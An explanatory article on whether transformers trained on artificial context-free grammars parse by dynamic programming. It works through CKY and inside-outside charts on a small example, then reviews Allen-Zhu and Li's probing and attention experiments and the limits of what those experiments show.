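# Do Transformers Trained on Context-Free Grammars Parse by Dynamic Programming?

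## How does a chart parser work, and what can attention do?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. In its generative form, it reads a sequence of symbols from left to right and, at every position, gives a probability for each symbol that could come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Finding out how a network trained on ordinary text arrives at its predictions is very hard, because nobody has a written-out algorithm for predicting English to compare the network with.

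Artificial languages are easier to study because an experimenter can sample strings from a formal grammar and know the true structure of each one. A formal grammar is a list of rules that generate strings with phrases nested inside phrases. Linguists and computer scientists have studied these grammars since the 1950s, and textbook algorithms can recover a string's structure from the string alone, a task known as parsing. The classic algorithms use dynamic programming, which means they solve each small piece of the problem once, store the answer in a table, and use the stored answers to solve larger pieces. The table is called a chart, and an algorithm that fills one is a chart parser. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on strings from such grammars and argued that the networks learn to combine phrases much as a chart parser does. Evaluating that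 claim requires knowing exactly what a chart parser stores and what the parts of a transformer can compute.

### Grammars, trees and ambiguity

A context-free grammar consists of terminals, nonterminals, rules and a start symbol. Terminals are the symbols that make up the finished string, while nonterminals stand for types of phrases and don't appear in it. Each rule rewrites a single nonterminal as a sequence of symbols. The grammar is called context-free because a rule applies regardless of the symbols around the nonterminal. Generation begins with the start symbol and applies rules until only terminals remain. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard definition and simplifies parsing by restricting grammars to Chomsky normal form, in which each rule rewrites a nonterminal as either two nonterminals or one terminal (with an exception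 for the empty string). This restriction doesn't exclude any context-free language, since every such language has a grammar in this form.

A probabilistic context-free grammar attaches a probability to each rule, and the probabilities of all rules that rewrite the same nonterminal sum to 1. One small example will serve throughout:

```
S → X C  (0.6)    S → A Y  (0.4)
X → A B
Y → B D
A → a     B → b     C → c
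D → c  (0.25)     D → d  (0.75)
```

Rules without a number have probability 1. This grammar generates the strings abc and abd and nothing else.

A parse tree records which rules produced a string, with the start symbol at the root and the terminals as leaves. In bracket notation, the string abd has a single tree, [S [A a] [Y [B b] [D d]]]. The string abc has two, [S [X [A a] [B b]] [C c]] and [S [A a] [Y [B b] [D c]]]. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a string is the sum of its trees' probabilities (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023, *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*). The two trees of abc have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

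Parsers refer to parts of a string by the gaps between symbols. Gap 0 lies before the first symbol, gap 1 after it, and so on, and the span (i, j] contains the symbols from position i+1 to position j. This notation lets neighbouring spans join without overlap, so (0, 2] followed by (2, 3] is (0, 3]. A span that one nonterminal covers in the parse tree is a constituent, and its last position is a constituent end, which Allen-Zhu and Li call an "NT-end" or "boundary". In the tree of abd, position 3 is the end of a D, a Y and an S.

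The string abc is globally ambiguous because the whole string has more than one parse. A substring is locally ambiguous if it can be analyzed in more than one way when taken alone. For example, c can be a C or a D, and ab can be a finished X or an A followed by the first symbol of a Y. So abd contains a local ambiguity, which the last symbol resolves, even though the complete string has only one parse.

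Many grammars have little local ambiguity. In a language of matched brackets, an opening bracket followed immediately by its closing partner always forms a pair, so a parser can commit to the pair at once. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with much more local ambiguity, so that a parser could not rely on immediate commitments. One of these grammars has only three terminals, 1, 2 and 3, and contains both the rule 8 → 1 2 and the rule 9 → 1 2 1, where 8 and 9 are nonterminals. After reading "1 2", a parser may have seen a complete 8 or the first two symbols of a 9, and similar ambiguities may continue for hundreds of symbols.

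### Filling the chart

Trying every tree is impractical for long strings. There are 2 ways to bracket three symbols into nested pairs, 4,862 ways for ten symbols, and about 1.8 billion for twenty. The CKY algorithm avoids this search. It is named after John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger, who found it independently in the 1960s. In *An Efficient Recognition and Syntax-Analysis Algorithm for Context-Free Languages*, Kasami (1966) wrote that he knew of no earlier general method whose running time did not grow exponentially with the length of the input. The textbook version of CKY uses Chomsky normal form, while Kasami's uses a different normal form.

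CKY has two steps. For single symbols, it enters a nonterminal N in the cell (i−1, i] if the grammar has a rule that rewrites N as the symbol at position i. For longer spans, it enters N in the cell (i, k] if the grammar has a rule N → L R and there is a split point j between i and k with L in (i, j] and R in (j, k]. It processes spans from shortest to longest, so it fills the cells for both parts before the cell for the whole. Each entry, or chart item, means that a given nonterminal can produce a given span.

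For abc, the parser fills the three single-symbol cells first. Cell (0,1] gets A, cell (1,2] gets B, and cell (2,3] gets both C and D, since either can produce c. The parser then fills the cells for spans of length two, which have one split point each. Cell (0,2] gets X, by the rule X → A B. In (1,3], the candidate pairs are B C and B D. No rule has B C on its right-hand side, but Y → B D matches the second pair, so the cell gets Y. The last cell, (0,3], has two split points. Splitting at 1 gives A and Y, which combine into S by S → A Y. Splitting at 2 gives X and C, which combine into S by S → X C. These two ways of building S are the two parses.

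The string abd differs only in its third symbol, so cell (2,3] gets only D. Cell (0,2] still gets X, and cell (1,3] still gets Y. In (0,3], the split at 1 yields S from A and Y, but the split at 2 pairs X with D, which no rule combines.

| Span | Chart of abc | Chart of abd |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1] | A | A |
| (1,2] | B | B |
| (2,3] | C, D | D |
| (0,2] | X | X |
| (1,3] | Y | Y |
| (0,3] | S, by two splits | S, by one split |

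CKY enters X in the second column even though X belongs to no parse of abd, whose only tree goes through Y. The entry is correct because the cell (0,2] depends only on the symbols a and b, which X can produce. An item like this is off-tree, while items that take part in some complete parse are on-tree. A parser finds the on-tree items in a second pass from the top. It starts at S over (0,3], follows each successful split down to its parts, and keeps what it reaches. In abd, the pass reaches A, Y, B and D but not X.

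Off-tree items result from working bottom-up, and they distinguish a chart parser from a device that finds the correct tree directly. Their number grows with local ambiguity, so they should be plentiful in a grammar like Allen-Zhu and Li's, which has three terminals and many short overlapping rules.

### Inside and outside probabilities

The chart so far holds only yes-or-no entries. Baker's inside-outside algorithm of 1979 replaces them with probabilities. The inside probability of a nonterminal N over the span (i, k] is the probability that N, once it is up for rewriting, produces exactly the symbols of that span. For a single symbol it is the probability of the rule. For longer spans it follows the same recipe as the CKY combination step:

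inside(N, i, k) = Σ over rules N → L R, Σ over split points j with i < j < k, of p(N → L R) × inside(L, i, j) × inside(R, j, k)

The inside recurrence uses the same loops as CKY, but it adds up the contributions of all rules and split points instead of checking whether at least one succeeds. In the chart of abc, D over (2,3] has inside probability 0.25, so Y over (1,3] has 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. In the top cell, the split at 1 contributes 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.1 and the split at 2 contributes 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6, so P(abc) = 0.7. For abd, D and Y both have inside probability 0.75. The top cell gets 0.4 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.3 from the split at 1 and nothing from the split at 2, so P(abd) = 0.3. The probabilities of the two strings sum to 1, as they should.

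The outside probability of N over (i, j] is the probability of everything else: that the start symbol produces the symbols before the span, then N, then the symbols after the span. At the top, S over the whole string has outside probability 1 and every other nonterminal has 0. Further down, N is either the right part or the left part of some larger constituent M:

outside(N, i, j) = Σ over rules M → L N, Σ over k < i, of p(M → L N) × inside(L, k, i) × outside(M, k, j)
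 + Σ over rules M → N R, Σ over k > j, of p(M → N R) × inside(R, j, k) × outside(M, i, k)

In *The estimation of stochastic context-free grammars using the Inside-Outside algorithm*, Lari and Young (1990) give both recurrences in full and note that the inside probabilities must be computed first, from the bottom up, and then the outside probabilities, from the top down. Multiplying an item's inside and outside probabilities gives the joint probability that the grammar generates the string and that N covers that span in its tree.

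| Item | abc: inside | abc: outside | abc: product | abd: inside | abd: outside | abd: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over (0,1] | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B over (1,2] | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C over (2,3] | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D over (2,3] | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| X over (0,2] | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y over (1,3] | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
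| S over (0,3] | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The row for X gives the probabilities for the off-tree item. In abd, its inside probability is 1 because X always produces ab, and its outside probability is 0 because no S can contain an X followed by a d. In abc, the product of the two is 0.6. Dividing by the probability of the string gives 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, which is the probability that the grammar built abc through X. The row for C in abd shows the reverse case, where a C would fit in that position but cannot produce the symbol there.

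An outside probability depends on the symbols to the right of the span, so a left-to-right reader that has only reached position 2 cannot compute it.

### Why the cost is cubic

A string of n symbols has n(n+1)/2 spans, and a span of length m has m−1 split points, so the parser tries (n³ − n)/6 combinations of span and split point for each two-part rule. That is 4 for the three-symbol example and about 7.4 million for a string of 354 symbols, roughly the length of a sample that Allen-Zhu and Li print. The chart's memory grows only with the square of n, as Kasami reported. Neither the number of combinations nor the memory depends on the number of parse trees, because parses that share a constituent also share its cell, and the parser builds it once.

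CKY's running time also depends on the size of the grammar. If every possible two-part rule exists, the number of rules grows as the cube of the number of nonterminals, so Nowak and Cotterell give CKY's full running time as proportional to the cube of the input length times the cube of the number of nonterminals.

Parsing does not require the cubic time that CKY takes. *An Efficient Context-Free Parsing Algorithm* (Earley, 1970) describes a chart parser that also takes cubic time in the worst case but only quadratic time when the grammar is unambiguous. In 1975, Leslie Valiant showed how to reduce parsing to multiplying matrices of zeros and ones, a reduction that *Truly Sub-cubic Algorithms for Language Edit Distance and RNA Folding* (2017) explains. Its running time depends on the best exponent for matrix multiplication, which was just under 2.373 in 2017 and is now 9/4, by the OpenAI method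 presented in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). A network could therefore, in principle, parse with fewer than cubically many operations, but it would be doing something other than plain CKY.

### From parsing to predicting the next symbol

At each position, a generative transformer must give probabilities for what follows the prefix. It never has to parse a complete string, which is the problem CKY solves. On the prefix ab, CKY fills in A, B and X, finds no S over (0,2], and correctly rejects ab as a sentence, but this doesn't directly help predict what comes next.

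The missing quantity is the prefix probability, the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, gives the probability that a symbol comes next as the prefix probability with that symbol appended, divided by the prefix probability without it. In the example, every string begins with ab, so that prefix has probability 1. The prefixes abc and abd have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so a perfect predictor gives c a probability of 0.7 after ab.

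To compute those numbers, a parser needs entries for constituents that have started but not ended. Stolcke builds on Earley's parser, whose chart already includes them. An Earley state is a rule with a dot marking how far the parser has got, plus the position where the constituent started. After ab, the relevant states are S → X • C, where the parser has found the X and still needs a C, and Y → B • D, where it has found the B and still needs a D. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, from the probabilities of the two S rules. C always produces c, while D produces c with probability 0.25 and d with probability 0.75. The next token is therefore c with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 and d with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

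An ordinary parser can produce the same result if the grammar is changed first. *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) gives each nonterminal a second version that stands for its unfinished form. For example, the rule Y → B D leads to two new rules: an unfinished Y is either an unfinished B, or a finished B followed by an unfinished D. The enlarged grammar generates exactly the prefixes of the original strings, and any chart parser can run on it unchanged. If the original rules have at most two symbols on the right, the new grammar is less than three times the size of the old one, up to a small constant.

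They also show how to compute the weights of all possible next symbols at once by differentiating the parser's computation, a method closely related to the outside algorithm. On a grammar with 35,016 rules, this step took about 1.2 times as long as parsing the prefix. Predicting the next symbol therefore requires more than a chart of finished constituents, but not much more computation.

Reading left to right also changes the order in which a parser fills the chart. When the nth symbol arrives, the only new cells are for the n spans that end there. Each span has fewer than n split points, so extending the chart by one symbol takes work proportional to n². The cells already filled don't change.

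The X over (0,2] is off-tree for abd, but it can't be ruled out at position 2, because c could still follow. It carries 0.6 of the probability at that point, so a predictor that dropped it would give c far too little probability.

### What the parts of a transformer do

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for every position in its input, and this vector initially encodes the symbol at that position. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result to what is already there. The running total therefore works as a workspace shared by all the layers, and interpretability researchers call it the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, Allen-Zhu and Li's base model, the vectors have 768 entries and there are 12 layers, so each position has a fixed amount of room, however long the string is.

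Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. For each position i, a head computes from the vector there a query, and from the vector at every position j that it may look at, a key and a value. All three come from multiplication by matrices that the network learned in training. The head scores each j by how well its key matches the query (the inner product of the two), and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

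output at i = Σ over j of weight(i, j) × value(j), with weight(i, j) = exp(query(i) · key(j)) / Σ over m of exp(query(i) · key(m))

Scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three positions give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. "Position i attends to position j" means that weight(i, j) is large. The output is a weighted average of values, so a head that spreads its weight over several positions mixes their values. The weights depend on the contents of the vectors and usually also on their positions, because the network receives some encoding of position. A head can therefore favour, say, the symbol three places back whatever that symbol is, which makes it harder to infer syntax from attention patterns.

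Attention weights show only which positions a head reads from. The information it copies from those positions depends on the value matrix, and later parts of the network may not use it.

The second part of a layer, the feed-forward layer, is a small network that works on each position separately. It applies a nonlinear function to the vector at that position and adds the result back to the vector. It is well suited to combining facts that attention has brought together. At position 2 of the prefix ab, for example, a head could attend to position 1 and copy over the fact that an A covers (0,1]. The residual stream at position 2 may already hold the fact that a B covers (1,2]. A feed-forward layer that receives both facts could then add the fact that an X covers (0,2]. A network could learn to do this, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained one does.

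Generative transformers use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, the network could copy the next symbol from the next position during training. Because abc and abd both begin with ab, the vector at position 2 is the same in both strings at every layer, and so is anything it represents about X. In a language of two strings, the network need not represent X at all, since a memorised table of prefixes would predict perfectly. It has to keep track of constituents only when the language is far too large to memorise. Models like BERT, which fill in a blank using the text on both sides, have no such mask, so outside probabilities are at least available to them.

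To find out what a residual stream contains, researchers freeze the network's weights and train linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes the vector at one position after some layer and predicts a known property, such as which nonterminal ends there. If the probe does well on strings it was not trained on, the vector contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

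*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a good probe should do badly on the bare symbol vectors that enter the network and well on the vectors its layers have processed, rather than simply score as high as possible. Otherwise the probe itself may be doing the parsing. The paper also cites Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), who tested probes on English sentences with correct syntax but no sensible meaning. Performance dropped significantly, which suggests that some of the probes' earlier success came from cues in meaning that correlate with syntax. Strings from an artificial grammar have no meaning, so probes can't rely on those cues, but they can still find information in a vector that the network never uses for its predictions.

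## What did Allen-Zhu and Li find in grammar-trained transformers?

Allen-Zhu and Li released their study in 2023, and the latest version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained the networks only on strings from the grammars, without the trees, rules or nonterminal names. To look for traces of the trees in the trained networks, they trained linear probes to predict nonterminals from the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors after a given layer) and measured which earlier positions each attention head attends to.

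### The cfg3 grammars

Most of the experiments use a family of five grammars that the researchers call cfg3. Each grammar has seven levels, with only the start symbol at level 1 and three symbols at each level below it. The symbols at level 7 are the terminals 1, 2 and 3. Every rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols from the next level down, and no symbol belongs to two levels. Generating a string takes six rounds of rewriting, so strings have between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 symbols. Rules that produce three symbols are not in Chomsky normal form, so textbook CKY can use them only after each is split into two rules linked by a new nonterminal.

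The grammars differ mainly in how many rules each nonterminal has:

| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median string length |
|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2, and no symbol directly follows itself within a rule | 278 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 |

The hardest grammar is cfg3f, and most of the numbers below come from it. At each of its middle levels, the three nonterminals have nine to twelve rules in total. Three symbols can form only 36 sequences of length two or three (9 pairs and 27 triples), so a quarter to a third of them match a rule, though a matching sequence may not be a constituent in a given string. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that a person with the full list of rules would probably need a large piece of scratch paper to work out the tree of a cfg3f string.

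Adding symbols makes a grammar easier to learn, because each combination of symbols then has fewer possible parents. Allen-Zhu and Li built two grammars with up to 27 and 81 symbols at a level, and the networks learned them easily. English is easy too. The researchers extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists parsed by hand. Its strings average 28 symbols, and an adverb followed by an adjective can only form an adjective phrase. A tiny transformer with 135,000 weights generated valid strings from this grammar about 95% of the time. Networks that small could not learn cfg3f at all, and GPT-2 small is only just large enough to learn it.

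Parts of a cfg3 string can be parsed in more than one way, but the whole string nearly always has just one parse tree. The probing experiments depend on this because they need a single correct answer at every position.

### Training, and checking that the models learned the language

The base model, GPT-2 small, has about 86 million weights and uses a learned vector for each absolute position. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two variants. One uses relative attention, which adds a learned term to the attention score for each pair of positions based on the distance between them. The other uses rotary embeddings, a faster way to make the scores depend on distance.

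Allen-Zhu and Li put a start marker and an end marker around each string, joined the strings end to end, and cut the result at random into training windows of 512 symbols. A window holds about two cfg3f strings and usually begins partway through one. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 96 windows per step, or about 4.9 billion symbols, all freshly sampled. A cfg3f-like grammar has at least 4¹⁰⁰ possible strings of length 300, so a test string almost certainly did not appear in training. Training on a fixed set of 100 million symbols led to similar conclusions.

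Allen-Zhu and Li did not repeat any training run, preferring to use the computing time for more grammars and settings, and they report no confidence intervals. We therefore can't tell how much results vary between runs, and a gap of a point or two between architectures might be chance. The gap between trained and untrained networks is far larger and holds across all five grammars.

To test whether the models had learned the language, the researchers had them generate complete strings, either from nothing or from the first 50 symbols of a real string, and used dynamic programming to check whether each result belonged to the grammar. A model could pass this test by repeating a few memorised strings, so they also checked for variety. They collected 20,000 valid strings from a model and looked at the sequences of lower-level nonterminals that each higher-level nonterminal had produced. By the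 reasoning behind the birthday paradox, if 20,000 random draws contain hardly any repeats, the pool they come from must be very large, on the order of 20,000², or 400 million. In cfg3f, the sequences between level 2 and level 6 passed the variety test, and the models' variety matched that of the grammar. The pool is larger than the number of weights in the network, which is strong evidence that the model had not memorised a list.

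The original GPT-2 design, with absolute positions, did worse on the two hardest grammars. Its probabilities of producing each symbol at each position differed visibly from the true ones. There is therefore more reason to think the relative-attention model has a parsing method, which makes it the better model to examine for one.

### A probe that reads many positions and stays linear

The probe has to predict, for every position in a string and every level from 2 to 6, which nonterminal covers that position in the true tree. An ordinary linear probe, which uses only the vector at that position, can't do this well. The first symbol of a constituent rarely determines the constituent's nonterminal, and causal masking keeps information about later symbols out of the vector there. The probe therefore also needs the vectors at later positions.

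A linear function of all the vectors in a window would take 512 × 768 = 393,216 numbers as input, too many to train comfortably. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the problem with a probe that has the shape of an attention layer:

scores at i = Σ over probe heads r, Σ over positions k of w(r, i, k) × f_r(hidden state at k)

Here f_r is a linear map from the 768 entries of a hidden state to one score per nonterminal. The weights w(r, i, k) come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but they are computed from learned vectors for the positions i and k rather than from the hidden states. The probe has 16 heads and predicts the nonterminal with the highest score.

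The probe is linear because its weights are constant after training, so each score is a fixed weighted sum of hidden-state entries. For position 40, for example, the probe might give position 42 a weight of 0.3 in every string. An ordinary attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states and then multiplies the hidden states by them, which is enough to let it find constituents by itself. With fixed weights, the probe can't adapt to where constituents end in a particular string, so most of the work of finding them must already be done in the hidden states.

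Even so, a probe with this many adjustable numbers might do well on almost anything. Zhao and colleagues' rule that a good probe should fail on unprocessed symbols applies here too, and Allen-Zhu and Li's version of the control is a network of the same design with random, untrained weights. Its hidden states contain the symbols and their positions in a scrambled form, but nothing that training could have added. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the probe named the right nonterminal on cfg3f, reading the last layer of the relative-attention model:

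| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| After 2,500 steps | 100 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| After 12,500 steps | 100 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| After 50,000 steps | 100 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| After 100,000 steps | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

Guessing among three nonterminals would give about 33% accuracy, so the probe gets some information even from the untrained network. This is expected at level 6, where a constituent is only two or three symbols long and neighbouring symbols often reveal it. The start symbol has few rules, so the early part of a string can belong to only a few nonterminals, which probably explains the fairly high accuracy at level 2. The effect is much stronger in cfg3h, where the probe on an untrained network already gets 92.8% at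 level 2. Level 4 is the most informative for cfg3f because its constituents are too long to recognise from a few symbols and too short to guess from position. Training raises accuracy there from 44.6% to 94.8%.

Allen-Zhu and Li write that the hidden states "almost perfectly encode" the nonterminals. This is fair for cfg3b, where the probe reaches 100% at every level, but on cfg3f the probe predicts the wrong level-3 nonterminal at about one position in fourteen.

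The table also shows that the model learns the lower levels first. After 2,500 steps it has nearly finished learning the lowest levels, while probe accuracy at level 2 is barely above that of the untrained network. Accuracy at the lower levels keeps improving slightly as the upper levels catch up. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by a principle from their earlier theoretical work, that training signals from the upper layers correct errors in the features of the lower ones. Extra training time alone might also account for gains this small. The absolute-position model learns in the same order but more slowly, and at 50,000 steps its probe reaches only 84.4% at level 3 and 80.5% at level 2.

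When the researchers probed all 12 layers, they found a similar order, with nonterminals near the terminals readable in early layers and those near the root only in later ones. A parser that builds long constituents out of short ones would produce this order, but so would many other methods, because a fact about a hundred symbols usually takes more layers to compute than a fact about three.

Prompted by this work, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that carry out the bottom-up parsing Allen-Zhu and Li describe, for grammars of fixed depth.

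### What is stored at a constituent end

A second set of probes predicts whether a constituent of a given level ends at each position. Their accuracies are very high, but a probe can score well without detecting any ends, because most positions are not ends. If cfg3f's rules average 2.5 symbols, which fits its median length (2.5⁶ is about 244), a level-2 constituent covers roughly 98 symbols, and a probe that always answered "no" at level 2 would be right about 99% of the time.

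| Boundary probe on cfg3f | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" (estimate) | 60 | 84 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| Untrained, random weights | 91.7 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Trained, relative attention | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

From level 5 upward, the untrained network does little better than the constant answer. The trained network is clearly better at levels 5 and 4. At level 2, the probe's 99.8% accuracy means about one error in every 500 positions, or one every two strings. A string has only two or three level-2 constituents, so the probe is good there but further from perfect than it first appears.

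Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the probes to find out where the information is. They set the weight w(r, i, k) to zero unless k was position i or, in a looser version, i or one of its two immediate neighbours. They tested whether the restricted probes could name the nonterminals that end at i. With the neighbours included, accuracy was almost perfect. It was also almost perfect for predicting whether a position is an end at all, which they had to check separately because naming the nonterminal at a known end is easier than finding the end.

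The neighbour on the right matters because of local ambiguity. Under the rules 8 → 1 2 and 9 → 1 2 1, for instance, the vector at the 2 can't always record whether an 8 has ended, but the vector one symbol later often can. In principle, resolving the ambiguity might take many more symbols, but Allen-Zhu and Li find that one is usually enough.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained DeBERTa, a BERT-like model that fills in blanks, on the same grammars, and it did not store the nonterminals near the root at the ends of their constituents. On cfg3g, the full probe on DeBERTa's hidden states reached 85.6% at level 3 and 90.5% at level 2, compared with 97.2% and 99.0% for the relative-attention model. They suggest that filling in a blank may require only the structure of the nearest 20 or so symbols, whereas a model that generates a whole string must track the largest constituents until they close.

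These probes test only for the nonterminals of the one correct tree. A network could therefore score perfectly even if its hidden states contained none of the chart's off-tree items, such as the X in the chart of abd. The labels also omit where each constituent begins, which a chart item includes along with the nonterminal and where it ends.

### Less regular grammars

The researchers chose cfg3 because every terminal is at the same depth and each nonterminal belongs to one level, so "the level-4 nonterminal at position 50" is always well defined. To see whether the results depend on this structure, they built three more families of five grammars each, in which a rule can rewrite a symbol as a single symbol, so branches of a tree can have different lengths. Models of GPT-2 small's size learned all three families well, and the relative and rotary versions learned them almost perfectly.

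Two of these families, cfg8 and cfg0, are globally ambiguous. Most positions therefore have no unique correct nonterminal, so Allen-Zhu and Li did not run probes on these two families. For the third family, cfg9, they generated grammars at random and threw away those in which sample strings had more than one parse. Probing worked on cfg9 much as it had on cfg3.

Excluding globally ambiguous strings is reasonable for a probe that needs one right answer, but those strings could help show which method a model uses. A parser that sums over all parses would have to represent several competing trees at once, in the right proportions, while a method that finds one good tree would not. For these strings, it would be natural to probe for probability estimates instead of single labels.

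Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that a network trained only on strings need not learn their particular grammar. Many grammars generate the same strings, and the network might represent any of them, or some mixture. It is therefore more surprising that the probe recovers their nonterminals, up to a linear transformation, than it would be if the network had seen the rules.

### Attention after subtracting the effect of distance

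In all the models, how much a head attends to an earlier position depends mainly on how far back that position is. Some heads concentrate on the last few symbols, and others spread their weight over much longer distances. Even the absolute-position model develops this pattern, although it has no built-in measure of distance. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models whose attention cannot depend on the string, and these learned the grammars surprisingly well.

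Level-6 constituents are two or three symbols long, so a head that always reads the symbol two places back will often go from one constituent end to the previous one without responding to syntax. The researchers removed this effect in two steps. For each head and each distance p, they averaged the attention weight over a sample of strings and over all pairs of positions p apart. Then they subtracted the average from each individual weight:

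corrected weight from j to i = weight from j to i − average weight of the same head at distance j − i

Suppose a head gives an average weight of 0.10 to the symbol three places back. If it gives 0.16 in one case, the position-corrected attention is +0.06, and if it gives 0.04 in another, it is −0.06. For each head and distance, the corrected weights average to zero over all pairs, so positive weights at one kind of position require negative weights at other positions the same distance back. A head that responded only to distance would have a corrected weight of zero everywhere.

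In a made-up stretch of 12 symbols, level-6 constituents might end at positions 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and level-5 constituents at 5 and 12. Because every tree is balanced, a level-6 constituent always ends where a level-5 one does. Allen-Zhu and Li classify each position by the level nearest the root at which a constituent ends there, so 5 and 12 count as level-5 ends, and 2, 7 and 10 as level-6 ends.

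On average, corrected attention is highest at the ends of constituents and falls off quickly on both sides. The researchers averaged it over all pairs in which the position being attended to was an end, then repeated the calculation for positions one or two places before or after an end. In the example, other positions attend more to position 5 or 7 than they would to position 6 at the same distance.

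The position doing the reading tends to be an end as well. For pairs of ends at the same level, the researchers shifted each position by one symbol in either direction. The average corrected attention fell sharply when they shifted the position being read, and less when they shifted the position doing the reading. They attribute this difference to an ambiguity that also affects the probes. The network may need to read one more symbol to detect that a constituent has ended, so the position just after an end may do some of the reading. If so, the claim that "ends attend to ends" is only approximately true.

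Among earlier constituent ends, the nearest gets the most attention. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the distance between two ends by counting constituents at the level of the end being read, rather than symbols. For every combination of levels, attention corrected for distance in symbols was greatest at the smallest possible count and declined as the count grew. From position 12 in the example, the favoured level-6 end is 10, ahead of 7 and 2, and the favoured level-5 end is 5. The correction is needed because, without it, any head that preferred nearby symbols would appear to prefer nearby ends.

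When Allen-Zhu and Li broke down the nearest-end pattern by layer, different layers showed it most strongly for different pairs of levels. Different heads also appeared to attend more to ends at different levels. This matches the probing of individual layers, where nonterminals near the root become readable in later layers. A head can use a level-3 end only once some earlier layer has marked it as one, but the match between the attention and probing averages doesn't establish that the heads depend on those marks.

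These attention results are all averages over many strings and pairs of positions, and some also average over all 144 heads. A positive corrected weight means that a head attends to constituent ends more than it typically attends to positions at that distance, but most of its attention may still go elsewhere. The averages don't show how often the pattern fails in individual strings. In the results averaged over heads, a strong preference in a few heads could produce the same value as a weak one in many.

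The researchers also did not change a trained network's hidden states or attention weights to see whether its predictions changed. The results show that nonterminals can be read from hidden states near constituent ends, and that attention heads attend to those ends more than distance alone would predict. The experiments do not show whether a head that attends to an earlier end copies the nonterminal stored there, or whether the next layer combines it with another. Allen-Zhu and Li regard the patterns as strong evidence of dynamic programming, but acknowledge that they cannot determine what each neuron does and that the heads and hidden states they identified "correlate with" such an algorithm.

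## What would attention have to do to count as dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li use a definition of dynamic programming to argue from correlations to an algorithm. A dynamic program has storage for the answers to small problems and a recurrence that computes the answer to a larger problem from them. Their probes give evidence about the storage, and their attention measurements give evidence about the recurrence. In their view, a network with both works much as a dynamic program does, even if nobody can write down exactly which program.

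### From stored nonterminals to attention

In their notation, DP(i, j, a) = 1 stands for the chart item that puts the nonterminal a over (i, j]. The recurrence for a rule a → b c is CKY's combination step:

DP(k, j, a) = 1 if some position i between k and j has DP(k, i, b) = 1 and DP(i, j, c) = 1

The probes found nonterminals at, or right next to, the positions where their constituents end. So b, which covers (k, i], is near position i, while c, which covers (i, j], is near position j, along with the a over (k, j] that the network has to compute. Some head at j therefore has to attend to i and copy the information there, which we can call a read of i from j. Since b ends at i, just before c begins, i and j are neighbouring constituent ends, and attention favours such pairs even after the correction for distance.

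The string abd from the example grammar has the tree [S [A a] [Y [B b] [D d]]]. At position 3, the network can recognise the D from the symbol alone. To find the Y over (1, 3], it has to read position 2, where the B ended. To find the S over (0, 3], it has to read position 1, where the A ended. Even if it reads the A early, it can't combine the A with the Y until it has found the Y, so it finds the S in a later layer. The last symbol of a cfg3 string ends a constituent at each of the six levels above the terminals. A network that built each constituent from the one below would need six successive combinations, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers. This bottom-up order fits the finding that nonterminals near the root become readable only in later layers.

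### A second recurrence for the next symbol

Finding finished constituents isn't enough to generate a string, so Allen-Zhu and Li add a second recurrence. DP₂(j, a) equals 1 if the symbol a, terminal or nonterminal, can come directly after the first j symbols:

DP₂(j, a) = 1 if there is a rule b → c a and a position i with DP(i, j, c) = 1 and DP₂(i, b) = 1

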